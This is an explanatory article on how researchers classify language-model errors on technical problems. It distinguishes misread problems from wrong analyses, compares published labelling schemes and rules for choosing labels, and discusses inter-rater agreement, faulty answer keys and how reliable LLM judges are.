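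Arithmetic looks much more important in the work of Wasiq and colleagues, who collected 696 problems from five engineering subjects. Before designing their eight stages, they ran a pilot with Gemini 2.0 Flash on problems from three of the subjects. An LLM judge compared the model's solutions with reference solutions and categorised the errors, and the researchers then inspected the errors by hand.

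| Subject | Arithmetic errors | Other frequent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 49 | 31 wrong formulas; 31 errors in boundary conditions |
| Heat and mass transfer | 45 | 31 wrong or unjustified assumptions |
| Mechanics of materials | 80 | 44 misused stress formulas; 36 misinterpretations of geometry |

Some of these categories again mix reading with analysis. A boundary condition specifies what happens at the edge of a system, such as where a fluid meets a pipe wall. A model can misread the condition from the figure, or it can correctly identify the wall as stationary but wrongly let the fluid slide freely along it.

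The arithmetic counts may also include some wrong analyses. In the pilot, misused equations and arithmetic errors tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.75. Wasiq and colleagues explain this as a cascade in which a wrong equation causes errors in the calculation that follows. But a wrong equation can be calculated correctly. The 1.67 mm in the bar example is what its formula gives, yet a judge comparing it with the reference value of 2 mm could record an arithmetic error as well. The correlations could also arise because harder problems produce more errors of both kinds.

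EngJudge, the scoring system that came out of the pilot, includes the cascade in its scores by multiplying each stage's own score by the average score of the stages it depends on, expressed as a fraction of ten. If the equations score 3 and the reasoning scores 7, faultless algebra drops from 10 to 5. This makes sense for awarding credit, but not for finding the source of an error. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for choosing equations fell from 8.14 to 5.48 after the adjustment, and its algebra score fell from 4.34 to 2.74. Algebra was its weakest stage both before and after the adjustment.

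EngJudge separates some kinds of wrong analysis. A wrong governing equation caps a stage's score at 3, while an invalid simplification, such as treating a changing process as steady, caps it at 4. However, a final answer within 5% of the reference loses no marks, so the midpoint error in the bar problem would not lower the final answer's score.

The scores warrant some caution. Nine engineering students' ratings correlated at 0.975 with EngJudge's, but the students could see its scores as they worked. The scores also depend heavily on which model is the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.87 out of 10 when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge and 0.95 when Qwen3-VL-32B was.

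### Ideas and implementations in programming

Programming contests make it easier to separate a plan from its execution, because a good contestant can often state the algorithm in a few sentences. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), medallists from international contests examined 125 failed programs by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants of similar rating. They labelled the root cause of each failure as an error in the idea or in the implementation, with finer categories under each.

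o3-mini's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the human programs and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation. All the errors in initialising variables or formatting input and output were in the human programs. Among o3-mini's 125 programs, the number that also failed the sample cases printed with the problem was 45 higher than among the human programs. This last comparison was unfair because o3-mini couldn't run its code before submitting it.

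These results describe a model from early 2025, and scores have risen a lot since. The best model in the original study was rated 2,116, whereas LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,887. The two root causes also don't include misreading the problem, so a program that perfectly solves the wrong problem has to count as an error of idea or of implementation, and idea seems the more natural choice.

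*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) separates reading, planning and coding more directly. Models wrote an editorial, a plain-language explanation of the algorithm, before writing the program. An experienced contest medallist then judged 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for the same 11 problems, without knowing which model had written which.

In this small sample of 22 editorials, inadequate algorithms were much more common than serious misreadings. Only one editorial got crucial details of the problem wrong, by adding a condition. Seven described an inadequate algorithm, and none of the resulting programs passed. Of the 15 programs based on correct editorials, 12 passed, two ran out of time and one crashed.

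One of GPT-5's failures clearly fits the definition of a wrong analysis. The editorial formulated the problem correctly but passed values only forwards through a network, when the solution also needed to work backwards. In another editorial, DeepSeek-R1's idea was correct, but its method checked a grid cell by cell when only the border cells needed checking. That method would give the right output but exceed the time limit, which is part of the problem, so this also counts as a wrong analysis.

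The expert's count of misreadings may be slightly low. DeepSeek-R1 treated a restricted "shift" in one problem as free movement, and the expert labelled the result a wrong algorithm. If the editorial solved the version with free movement, the error would count as a misunderstood problem under the substitute-problem test.

Hadhoud and colleagues also gave 19 models editorials written by the people who had set or tested the problems. On average, the models solved 23.1% of 83 problems with their own editorials and 37.7% with these. GPT-5 rose from 68.7% to 83.1%. The remaining failures must have come largely from implementation, since the models already had a correct plan. The gain is harder to interpret, because a good editorial can correct either a misreading or a bad algorithm.

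Newer studies divide the errors differently, and the proportions vary with the model and the task. *FrontierOR* (2026) covers large optimisation problems, such as routing goods through a network. Errors in specifying constraints were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1% of its labels, while implementation errors were the largest for Claude Fable 5, at 32.0%. A typical constraint error is leaving out a capacity limit. The model may have overlooked the sentence that states the limit, or failed to turn it into mathematics.

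For everyday software, *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) lists 71 cases of an incorrect algorithm or strategy. It separately counts 36 cases where the model chose the wrong ready-made function and 32 where it gave the right function the wrong inputs. Many of the wrong-input cases are probably closer to a missing fact than to a bad plan, since the researchers suggest that models mix up the conventions of similar libraries.

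### Answering the textbook's problem

The definition is hard to apply when a response relies too heavily on a textbook solution. In a standard exercise, a weightless bar is held at one end and loaded at the other. The loaded end deflects by PL³/3EI, which is 8 mm with the numbers used above. A response that gives 8 mm for the 400 N bar may have analysed the problem badly, or it may have solved the textbook problem instead.

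A formula that would be right for some other problem doesn't show that the model misread the question, because almost any wrong formula fits some other problem. Claude's rule for the cruise control, for example, suits a textbook system without the extra zero. But the question never mentioned a zero, and the solver had to find it from the controller's equation, so missing it was an error of analysis.

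The bar's weight is different because the question states it. If a response describes a bar with a single load and never mentions the 400 N weight, the labeller can name the substitute problem and point to the words the model ignored. If the response says that the weight is small enough to neglect, the model has read those words but made a bad assumption. Guo and colleagues' category of over-reliance could cover both responses, although the first calls for a reminder of the question and the second for a better sense of when weight matters.

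A response could also list the 400 N among its givens, write PL³/3EI without comment and answer 8 mm. It may have copied the weight and then overlooked it, or neglected it without saying so. This case is borderline because the working doesn't favour either explanation.

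## Borderline cases and the rules used to decide them

A borderline case is a wrong response that fits the stated definitions of both labels. One example is the answer of 30 to the car problem, obtained by solving (60 + x)/2 = 45.

A labeller could defend calling this a misunderstood problem, because 30 is the correct answer to a different problem: "The mean of the outward and return speeds is 45 miles per hour. What was the return speed?" A reader who knows averages from test scores could easily take "the average rate of the round trip" to mean the mean of the two speeds.

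The case for a wrong analysis is just as good. The response has the right outward speed and the right unknown, and it treats 45 as an average speed. Its formula is even correct for some journeys. A car that spends t hours at each speed covers 60t + xt miles in 2t hours, so its average speed is

$$\frac{60t + xt}{2t} = \frac{60 + x}{2}$$

The formula holds only for equal times, but the car problem has equal distances. On this reading, the mistake is like treating the bar's weight as a single force at its midpoint, because both apply a sound rule where it doesn't hold.

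Further working could show which label applies. If the response defines average speed as total distance over total time, then simplifies this to (60 + x)/2 because the two legs are equally long, it has understood the term but made an error in simplifying, so this is a wrong analysis. If it says "the two speeds must average 45" and never considers time, a misunderstood problem is more likely. A response that contains only the equation favors neither label.

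### Terms whose meaning is a formula

"Average speed" means total distance divided by total time, so a solver with the wrong formula for it also has the wrong meaning. A labeller can hardly call the analysis wrong without also calling the reading wrong. In the egg problem, however, understanding the lower limit of "at least 200 eggs" takes only ordinary English, so a model can overlook it and still know all the mathematics the problem needs.

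Specialised problems contain many more terms like "average speed". *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. One is to find the Page time of a "black string", roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. The solver has to compare two kinds of minimal surface. The wording is deliberately terse, and Chandra and colleagues say that deciphering it takes a deep understanding of recent work in the field. They expect a person to start by finding a paper on a similar problem with one more dimension, which explains both the terms and the method.

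If a response compares the wrong surfaces, the cause may be a misunderstanding of which surfaces the problem means or a bad analysis of the black string. A solver would learn which surfaces are meant and how to analyse the string from the same paper, so a labeller is unlikely to find evidence that the model interpreted the question correctly but got the physics wrong.

Rewording the problem doesn't distinguish a misunderstanding from a wrong analysis either, because replacing "average rate" with "total distance divided by total time" would help a model whether it had misread the term or forgotten the formula.

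Borderline cases may make up a larger share of errors as models improve. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) sorts wrong answers in quantum field theory into conceptual, calculation, strong-prior and instruction-following errors. Conceptual errors dominate among weaker models but are uncommon among stronger ones. Stronger models usually apply the right physics but still miscalculate, substitute a familiar textbook result for the one the question needs, or solve for a different quantity than the one asked for.

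The response that gives 8 mm for the heavy bar would fit the strong-prior category, much as it fits Guo and colleagues' category of over-reliance. Neither category shows whether the model overlooked the bar's weight or treated it as negligible.

### Other borderline cases

A response can restate a condition and then give an answer that violates it. Suppose a response to the egg problem copies out "at least 200 eggs", lists 157 and 313 as candidates, and picks 157. Because the response restates the limit, Yoshida and colleagues would probably record a wrong choice among candidates, which they count as a reasoning error. If it had never listed 313, they might have put the same answer under ignored conditions.

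*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model's working on a geometry problem. A chord AB cuts off an arc of 120°, and point C lies on that arc. Point D divides the chord into AD = 2 and DB = 1, and DC = √2. The task is to find the area of triangle ABC.

The model correctly states that C is on the 120° arc, then halves 120° and gives 60° for the angle at C. The angle is half of the arc on the other side of the chord. That arc is 240°, so the angle should be 120°. The model's answer would be correct if C were on the longer arc. A labeller could call this a misread position or a misapplied theorem.

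The mistake doesn't have to change the answer. When two chords cross, the products of their parts are equal. Here 2 × 1 = √2 × √2, so D is the midpoint of the chord from C through D. The chord's other end is on the longer arc, at the same distance from AB as C, so both positions give a triangle of area 3√2/4, or about 1.06.

Published categories can be hard to tell apart in such cases. Yoshida and colleagues define "Misinterpretation of Conditions in the Problem Statement" as misinterpreting a given condition and reasoning from that interpretation. They define "Incorrect Reasoning of Conditions in the Problem Statement" as misprocessing the conditions and so choosing an unsuitable method or theorem. The first counts as a failure to understand the problem and the second as a logical error. The answer 30 fits both definitions, because the response takes "average rate" to mean the mean of two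 speeds and reasons from that, but also misprocesses the condition and so chooses an unsuitable formula.

Moving all 12 cases of incorrect reasoning of conditions to problem understanding would change Yoshida and colleagues' totals little, raising that category's share of labels from 29% to 31%. The remedies for the two kinds of error also overlap. To prevent frequent errors, Yoshida and colleagues ask the model in a prompt whether it has introduced any assumptions that the problem doesn't state. They intend this question to catch both misinterpreted conditions and inappropriate theorems.

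An early misreading can also produce a wrong equation later. In the bar problem, a response that puts the 600 N load in the middle of the bar will calculate the load's contribution to the sag as 5PL³/48EI, while the correct solution uses PL³/3EI. A labeller comparing the two solutions line by line will find a wrong formula, but 5PL³/48EI is correct for a load in the middle. The response therefore contains only one error, the misreading, and moving the load to the end of the bar gives the correct 10 mm.

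If the response also replaces the bar's weight with a force at the midpoint, its answer is 4.17 mm. Moving the load to the end then gives 9.67 mm, so correcting one error reveals a second, as with the answer 147 to the egg problem.

Ambiguous problems need a different check. Suppose a problem asks for the average power in a 5 Ω resistor driven by a 10 V alternating supply. Engineers usually quote alternating voltages as rms values, which would make the average power 10²/5 = 20 W. A response that treats 10 V as the peak voltage gets half of that, 10 W. The convention favours 20 W, but the problem doesn't label the voltage as rms or peak, so a response that states its assumption and calculates correctly contains no clear error.

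A solver's confusion isn't enough to make a problem ambiguous. People who know the term "average speed" agree on what it means, so the car problem has one answer even if many beginners would get 30. The alternating supply problem is less clear because competent readers might disagree about it.

### How published schemes divide the same errors

Some researchers don't separate misreading from wrong analysis. Yang and colleagues train models that score each step of a solution as right or wrong, and they asked people to check the scores that LLM judges had given. To prepare the checkers, they divided mathematical errors into operation errors, such as miscalculations, and conceptual errors, which include both misinterpreting the problem and applying mathematics improperly. Grouping these two together does no harm for their purpose, since either one makes a step wrong.

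Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting While Learning*, trained a small model to solve scientific problems, using tools such as simulators when needed. They had GPT-4o sort the small model's errors into calculation mistakes, reasoning errors and knowledge gaps. Their instructions count both misinterpreting concepts and failing to understand the question as knowledge gaps. That makes some sense if the model doesn't know a term, but the same rule would also count overlooking the word "not" as a knowledge gap.

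Lyu and colleagues first checked whether the model could solve each failed problem with tools, and recorded an "agent limitation" if it couldn't. A model that misunderstood the question the same way both times would usually fail both times, so some misreadings would never have reached GPT-4o.

In *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), engineers labeled wrong answers to engineering problems. The paper's category "setup or assumption" covers responses that frame the problem wrongly before applying any equation, for example by using a wrong boundary condition or ignoring a constraint. A model that ignores a constraint has often misread the problem. A wrong boundary condition may also come from a misreading, or it may be a bad assumption about a problem the model read correctly.

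*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 60 models over 30 months on exam questions from Chinese universities, in subjects from engineering to law. In its error categories, misunderstanding is separate from a knowledge gap. A model misunderstands a question when it misinterprets what is being asked or misses a decisive cue, such as the word "first" in a question about the earliest example. It has a knowledge gap when it lacks the subject knowledge needed to answer.

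*PRL-Bench* (2026), a set of research problems in physics, gives its LLM judge no category for misreading the problem. The closest is "incomplete", which includes failing to satisfy the requirements of the task. Inappropriate formulas and incorrect boundary conditions share another category, and unjustified assumptions count as derivation errors.

The table shows where each scheme would probably put a misread condition, a wrong formula and the answer 30.

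| Scheme | Misread condition | Wrong formula or principle | The answer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues | Problem understanding | Logic and reasoning, or mathematical concepts | Any of these |
| Yang and colleagues | Conceptual | Conceptual | Conceptual |
| Lyu and colleagues | Knowledge gap | Knowledge gap or reasoning | Knowledge gap |
| Gull and colleagues | Setup or assumption | Formula or principle | Either |
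| *LLMEval-Fair* | Misunderstanding | Knowledge gap or logical reasoning | Knowledge gap or misunderstanding |
| *PRL-Bench* | Incomplete, if anything | Formulaic or conceptual | Formulaic or conceptual |

The answer 30 is easy to label with a broad category, but only because the label is less specific. The finer schemes require the labeller to choose between categories, so those schemes need a rule for choosing.

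### Rules for choosing a label

One common rule is a fixed order of priority. In *LLMEval-Fair*, each wrong response gets exactly one label, and if several apply, knowledge gaps come before misunderstandings, which come before errors in logic, factual errors and wrong formats. The engineers in Gull and colleagues' study instead answer six questions in order and stop at the first yes:

1. Does the response invent a value, constant or equation?
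2. Is its setup or one of its assumptions wrong?
3. Does it use the wrong formula or principle?
4. Is there an error in the units?
5. Is there an error of sign or direction?
6. Is there a mistake in the arithmetic or algebra?

The aim is to record the most fundamental error and not one of its consequences.

These two orders can give the same response opposite labels. For example, a response might ignore a stated constraint and also use a wrong formula because the model doesn't know the right one. The engineers would stop at the second question and record a setup error. Under *LLMEval-Fair*'s order, the response counts as a knowledge gap, and the ignored constraint is not counted.

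To see how much the choice of rule can matter, suppose that out of 100 wrong answers, 30 only misread the problem, 40 only analyse it wrongly, and 30 do both.

| Rule | Misunderstood problem | Wrong analysis | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading takes priority | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong analysis takes priority | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| First error counts, and the misreading comes first in 20 of the 30 mixed cases | 50 | 50 | 100 |
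| Every label that applies | 60 | 70 | 130 |

The responses are the same in every row, but whether misreading is the main problem or the lesser one depends on the rule. When responses can have several labels, a study must also choose whether to report percentages of responses or of labels. The 60 misreadings are 60% of the responses but 46% of the labels. If a study reports how many responses have both errors, readers can convert its figures from one rule to another.

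*LLMEval-Fair* reports one label per response, so readers can only work out a range for the share of failures that involved a misunderstanding. Knowledge gaps account for 47.7% of the failures and misunderstandings for 39.8%. Knowledge gaps take priority when a response has both, so any number of the responses labelled as knowledge gaps may also contain a misunderstanding. If the labellers followed this order consistently, the share could be anywhere from 39.8% to 87.5%.

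A priority order is less useful when a single error can be described in two ways. An engineer labeling the answer 30 has to decide at the second question whether the response framed the problem wrongly. If the engineer says yes whenever in doubt, all such cases become setup errors. That would make the labels more consistent, but the count of setup errors would mix clear misreadings with cases that nobody could decide.

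Counting only the first error in an answer avoids ranking the categories. Newman's interviewers did this with schoolchildren, and researchers who train models to score solutions step by step have often done something similar. According to Yang and colleagues, the usual practice is to keep the steps of a wrong solution up to its first error and discard the rest, on the assumption that everything after the error is wrong too.

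That assumption fails for models that correct themselves. Yang and colleagues tested three existing scoring models on two sets of solutions that all ended in correct answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model writing the solutions had later corrected. The best scoring model rated 98% of the error-free solutions as correct and 88% of the self-corrected ones. The other two rated 93% and 79% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 59% and 27% of the self-corrected ones.

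A response's first error can mislead a labeller if the response later corrects it. A response to the car problem might write the return time as x/120, notice the mistake and change it to 120/x, then compute 240 − 90 as 160 and answer 33.75. Its first error is the wrong equation, but the subtraction error caused the wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues use two rules for self-correction. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, while a step that corrects the error, or starts a new approach without errors, counts as right. For labelling whole responses, the natural equivalent is to record the first error that the response never corrects. Labellers should be careful with the first rule, because counting every wrong step separately would give the response that put the load in the middle of the bar several errors instead of one.

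Allowing several labels keeps the most information, because a single label can hide some of the errors in a response. In one climate question from Lyu and colleagues' study, for example, the model must choose how the temperature in the Yemeni city of Ibb changes between 2015 and 2100 in a particular scenario. The correct choice is "stable". The model gives temperatures of 26.25°C and 27.03°C, which GPT-4o judged to be wrong after comparing the response with the correct solution. The model then calculates the rise between these temperatures as 0.27%, when it is 2.97%. Finally, it treats 0.27% as close enough to 2.7% and chooses "steady increase by 2.7%".

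GPT-4o classified the response as a knowledge gap, although it also contains a calculation slip and a very odd inference. GPT-4o's instructions required a single category but included no rule for choosing when several applied. A scheme with multiple labels could record all three errors, but it would still need a rule against counting an error's consequences as new errors.

*PRL-Bench* reduces the difficulty by dividing each problem into subtasks and asking the judge for one primary error type in each. If a model misreads a condition in one subtask and uses a wrong formula in another, both errors can appear in the results. Within a subtask, the judge still has to decide which error is primary.

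### Faulty problems and answer keys

Neither label applies if the response is right and the answer key is wrong, or if the problem allows the response's answer, as in the case of the pupil who kept twelve sweets. Yoshida and colleagues have a category for such cases, which also includes responses that differ from the key only in something like a missing unit. The engineers in Gull and colleagues' study could choose "no error".

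Faulty items account for a larger share of recorded failures as models get better. Suppose 20 of 1,000 problems have a wrong answer key, and two models solve those 20 correctly. If the weaker model fails 380 of the other problems, 5% of its 400 recorded failures are due to the keys. If the stronger model fails 20 of the others, half of its 40 recorded failures are due to the keys.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six sets of physics test problems and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Errors in the test materials accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. In two of the sets, the experts repaired problems where they could, by correcting the reference solution or adding assumptions needed for a unique answer. A model that answered the original version of such a problem using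 a different reasonable assumption did not misread the problem.

Experts also make mistakes when they write problems and solutions. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems that Chandra and colleagues collected. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Two problems also left conventions unspecified, which was discovered only after the final runs. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept the conventions that models had used in those runs, so a later model that chose another reasonable convention could still be marked wrong.

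Software tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified gives models programming tasks from real software projects and runs tests on the results. According to Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. A labeller who trusted such a test would look for a misread requirement or a bad algorithm in a correct program.

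Sometimes the answer key is correct but the grading program marks down an equivalent answer. One of Gull and colleagues' problems asks for a signal after a system keeps only every third sample. The key gives cos(15πn/8), where n is a whole number, and a model answered cos(πn/8). The two are equal because 15π/8 is 2π − π/8 and adding whole turns doesn't change a cosine. The program looked for the numbers in the key and gave the answer only partial credit, but both experts who read it marked it correct.

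Experts can check for the opposite mistake, blaming the question for a wrong answer. In Gull and colleagues' study, many of the wrong answers on six types of problem were within 5% of the answer key, which might have meant that the wording allowed more than one answer. For each type, three experts in the relevant branch of engineering read the problem and one of these wrong answers. They all agreed that the question had a single correct answer and that the model's answer was wrong.

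## Who assigns the labels and how far they agree

Errors in engineering solutions can look quite different depending on who labels them and how. In *EngChain*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify the errors, and it attributed 59% to wrong concepts and 14% to calculation. For EngTrace, the later version of the same set of test problems, they had engineers read wrong answers instead, and the engineers attributed 64% to calculation.

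Figures like these are of little use if a second labeller would have produced different ones. The simplest check is to have two people label the same answers and calculate how often they agree, but this percentage is misleading when one label is rare. If only a few answers in a hundred contain a misreading, two labellers who never look for misreadings will agree on every answer and miss every misreading.

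Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement two labellers would reach by giving out labels at random at their usual rates, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two labellers each label 10% of answers "misread" and agree on 86% of all answers. If they labelled independently, both would choose "misread" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of answers and "not misread" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

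Kappa is so low because the two labellers agree on only 3 of the 17 answers that either of them called misread. Out of 100 answers, both called the same 3 misread, and each picked another 7 that the other did not. If each had called half of the answers misread and they had still agreed on 86% of all 100, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.72.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. Before using their problem templates, Gull and colleagues had three experts in each branch of engineering approve or reject them. The electrical engineers agreed more often than the mechanical engineers (90% vs. 80% of the time) but had a lower kappa (0.365 vs. 0.627). In two other branches the experts approved every template, which made chance agreement 100% and left kappa undefined.

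Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, assumes less agreement by chance when one label dominates. It is 0.926 for the electrical engineers and would be 0.83 for the two labellers above, whose kappa was 0.22. The count "3 of 17" is more informative than either statistic, so a study of something as rare as misreading should publish the counts too.

### Two counts of engineering errors

EngChain has 90 problem templates, each of which generates 15 problems with different numbers. Software compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions with the reference solutions. It flagged a reference step if no step in the response both resembled it in meaning and gave a number within 2% of the reference value. An LLM judge then read the 4,118 flagged steps and called 3,045 of them valid alternatives. One analysis failed, which left 1,072 errors.

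The judge in EngChain labeled 7.6% of the errors "input errors", meaning that the model used the right formula with a wrong number from the problem or an earlier step. This is EngChain's closest category to a misreading, although a model that miscopies its own earlier result has not misread the problem.

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o according to the paper's text, but Gemini 2.5 Pro according to the caption of the results table. If the caption is right, Gemini was judging its own output. Gull and colleagues left comparisons with human labellers and other judges for future work.

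EngTrace has 150 templates and covers two more branches of engineering. Three engineers read each of 137 wrong answers and applied the six ordered questions described earlier, giving 411 readings. The answers came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and gpt-oss-20b, and Google's Gemma 4 26B.

| | EngChain | EngTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | One LLM judge | Three engineers per answer |
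| What receives a label | A step that doesn't match the reference | An answer whose final result is wrong |
| Wrong concept, formula or principle | 634 (59%) | 73 (18%) |
| Setup or assumption | No such category | 37 (9%) |
| Calculation | 153 (14%) | 261 (64%) |
| Other errors | 285 (27%) | 19 (5%) |
| No error | Left out of the total | 21 (5%) |

The engineers and the judge labelled different responses, so the engineers' labels do not overturn the judge's verdict. The models, problems, categories and unit of counting also differed. In EngChain, one wrong equation can cause several steps to differ from the reference, and each of those steps may count as a conceptual error. In EngTrace, each engineer gives the whole answer one label.

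The two studies also differ in which errors they can detect. EngChain's software ignored numerical differences below 2%, while EngTrace generally marks a final answer wrong if it is off by more than about 0.2%. If an arithmetic slip in the bar problem gave 9.95 mm instead of 10 mm, EngTrace would count the error and EngChain would probably miss it. Small slips are therefore more likely to appear in the engineers' count.

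Calculation errors also made up a smaller share of the engineers' labels on harder problems, falling from 88% on easy ones to 57% on advanced ones, while wrong formulas rose from 3% to 28%. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B answered with extended reasoning switched off, which may have led to more slips.

The engineers check for calculation errors last, so the order of their questions can't explain the high share of these errors. Checking for them first could only have increased that share.

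The contrast shows that a claim like "most errors are conceptual" may not hold under a different method, even when the same team writes the problems. It doesn't show that the judge mislabelled the steps or that newer models understand concepts better. To compare the labellers, the judge would have to label the 137 answers, or the engineers would have to label a sample of the flagged steps.

### How much the engineers' kappa says about misreading

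The engineers' kappa was 0.912. Any two engineers agreed on about 95% of answers, compared with about 45% expected by chance, which was high because calculation errors were so common. The published counts imply that all three engineers agreed on 127 of the 137 answers and that one disagreed with the other two on the remaining 10. Seven of those 10 answers came from gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the four models, and none came from Claude Sonnet 5.

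Calculation errors were easier to agree on. Most or all of the engineers chose that label for 87 answers, and the counts imply that they were divided on at most three of these. They were divided on at least seven of the other 50. The 87 answers raised kappa, but without them it would still have been between 0.82 and 0.86, which is good agreement.

Agreement on setup errors is more relevant here, because that category includes ignored constraints, but it is harder to measure, since setup was the majority label for only 13 answers. In at least four and at most eight cases, the engineers disagreed about whether the error was one of setup. Treating every other label as "not setup" gives a kappa between 0.76 and 0.88, which is still good.

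The ordered list probably helped too, because it determines which label applies when a response has both a setup error and a wrong formula. A list that put formulas before setup could have produced the same kappa with different labels.

Even a kappa of 1 would not have shown that engineers can tell a misreading from a wrong analysis, because the setup category includes both. The model also has little opportunity to misread the problems, because they are text-only and usually state the data plainly, and the prompt instructs the model to list the known values and the quantity to find before solving.

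A separate study in the same paper suggests that agreement changes with the task. Fifteen engineers, three per branch, labelled 300 responses from five other models.

| What the engineers judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer was correct | 0.966 |
| Whether the response reached each key intermediate result | 0.880 |
| Whether each step was correct, and the type of error if not | 0.781 |

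Each engineer also labelled seven responses a second time without seeing their first labels. The kappa between an engineer's two sets of labels was 0.828, only a little above the 0.781 between different engineers on steps. Some of the disagreement between engineers may therefore come from inconsistency rather than different views of what counts as an error. This inconsistency also suggests that an LLM judge shouldn't have to match a human labeller perfectly, since human labellers don't perfectly match their own earlier labels.

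### What LLM judges miss

An LLM judge can label thousands of errors that nobody has time to read, but it may be better at finding some kinds than others. Gull and colleagues tested this by planting one defect in each of 120 correct responses. Half the defects changed a digit in an intermediate result, and the rest misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any numbers.

Four models served as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Each received every altered step and, separately, the original. MiMo-V2.5-Pro failed to reply in some cases.

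| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Changed digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of the judges flagged an unaltered step, but they caught conceptual and arithmetical defects at different rates, which would badly distort a count of error types. Half of the planted defects were conceptual and half were arithmetical, yet conceptual defects made up 32% of those GPT-5 caught and 16% of those Claude Opus 4.5 caught.

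Real conceptual errors may be easier to catch than planted ones, because a wrong formula usually changes the result. One planted step gives the hydraulic radius of a channel as its wetted perimeter divided by its area, but the calculation that follows correctly divides area by perimeter and gets the right answer, 0.864 m. A person might call this a writing mistake. GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 called it a conceptual error, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro did not.

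This weakness would reduce the number of conceptual errors a judge reports, so it can't explain why EngChain's judge found so many. A result from Gull and colleagues may be more relevant to EngChain. They used a similar step-matching method and had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the steps that didn't match the reference. Excluding one weaker model's responses, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the steps that experts had marked incorrect.

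EngChain used a different judge, but that judge may have been similarly lenient when it labeled 74% of the flagged steps valid alternatives. In the responses with correct final answers that the experts read, 175 of the 178 incorrect steps were calculation slips. If EngChain's judge also missed slips like these, it would have undercounted calculation errors in particular.

### Categories written by a model

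People wrote the categories in EngChain and EngTrace. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model both to write the categories and to assign them. In its method, ErrorMap, an LLM reads each wrong response alongside the question, any reference answer and up to three correct responses from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, looks for the first major error and describes it in a short phrase. An LLM then groups the phrases into categories and assigns each phrase to one of them.

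ErrorAtlas has 17 error categories and comes from applying ErrorMap, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. "Specification misinterpretation" is the second most common category, with 11.5% of errors. On three sets of hard questions, mostly in mathematics and science, its share is 6%, compared with 35% for logical reasoning. The other datasets include tasks such as calling software functions and summarising medical notes, so the 11.5% is weak evidence of how common misinterpretation is on technical problems.

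Neither figure is a count of misreadings, because the category includes both misunderstood requirements and parameters in the wrong format, which a model can produce even when it has understood the request. Some of the subcategories show that other misreadings are classified elsewhere.

| Subcategory | Main category in ErrorAtlas |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted meaning of a constraint | Specification misinterpretation |
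| Misinterpreted problem structure | Logical reasoning |
| Omitted constraint | Counting |
| Misidentified goal | Incorrect identification |
| Misapplied formula | Computation |

The last row shows that wrong analyses are also scattered across categories. One response to a geometry problem applies a formula for the greatest number of regions that planes can create, although the problem's nine planes don't meet the formula's conditions. It answers 166 instead of 48. ErrorAtlas puts this error under computation, but it is a wrong analysis by the definitions used here.

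The LLM's explanation of that error also leaves out part of what went wrong. The usual formula for n planes, (n³ + 5n + 6)/6, gives 130 for nine planes, so the response must have used a different formula or made another mistake.

The method loses some information when it reduces an error to a phrase. One problem asks for all positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order, and the response finds all three orders but reports only one as its final answer. The LLM summarizes this error as "Incomplete solution set". The LLM that assigns the categories receives only this phrase, which doesn't show whether the model overlooked the request for every solution, missed some in its search, or found them and failed to report them.

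Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested the assignments with another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each sampled error, the model had to choose between the assigned category and another picked at random. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

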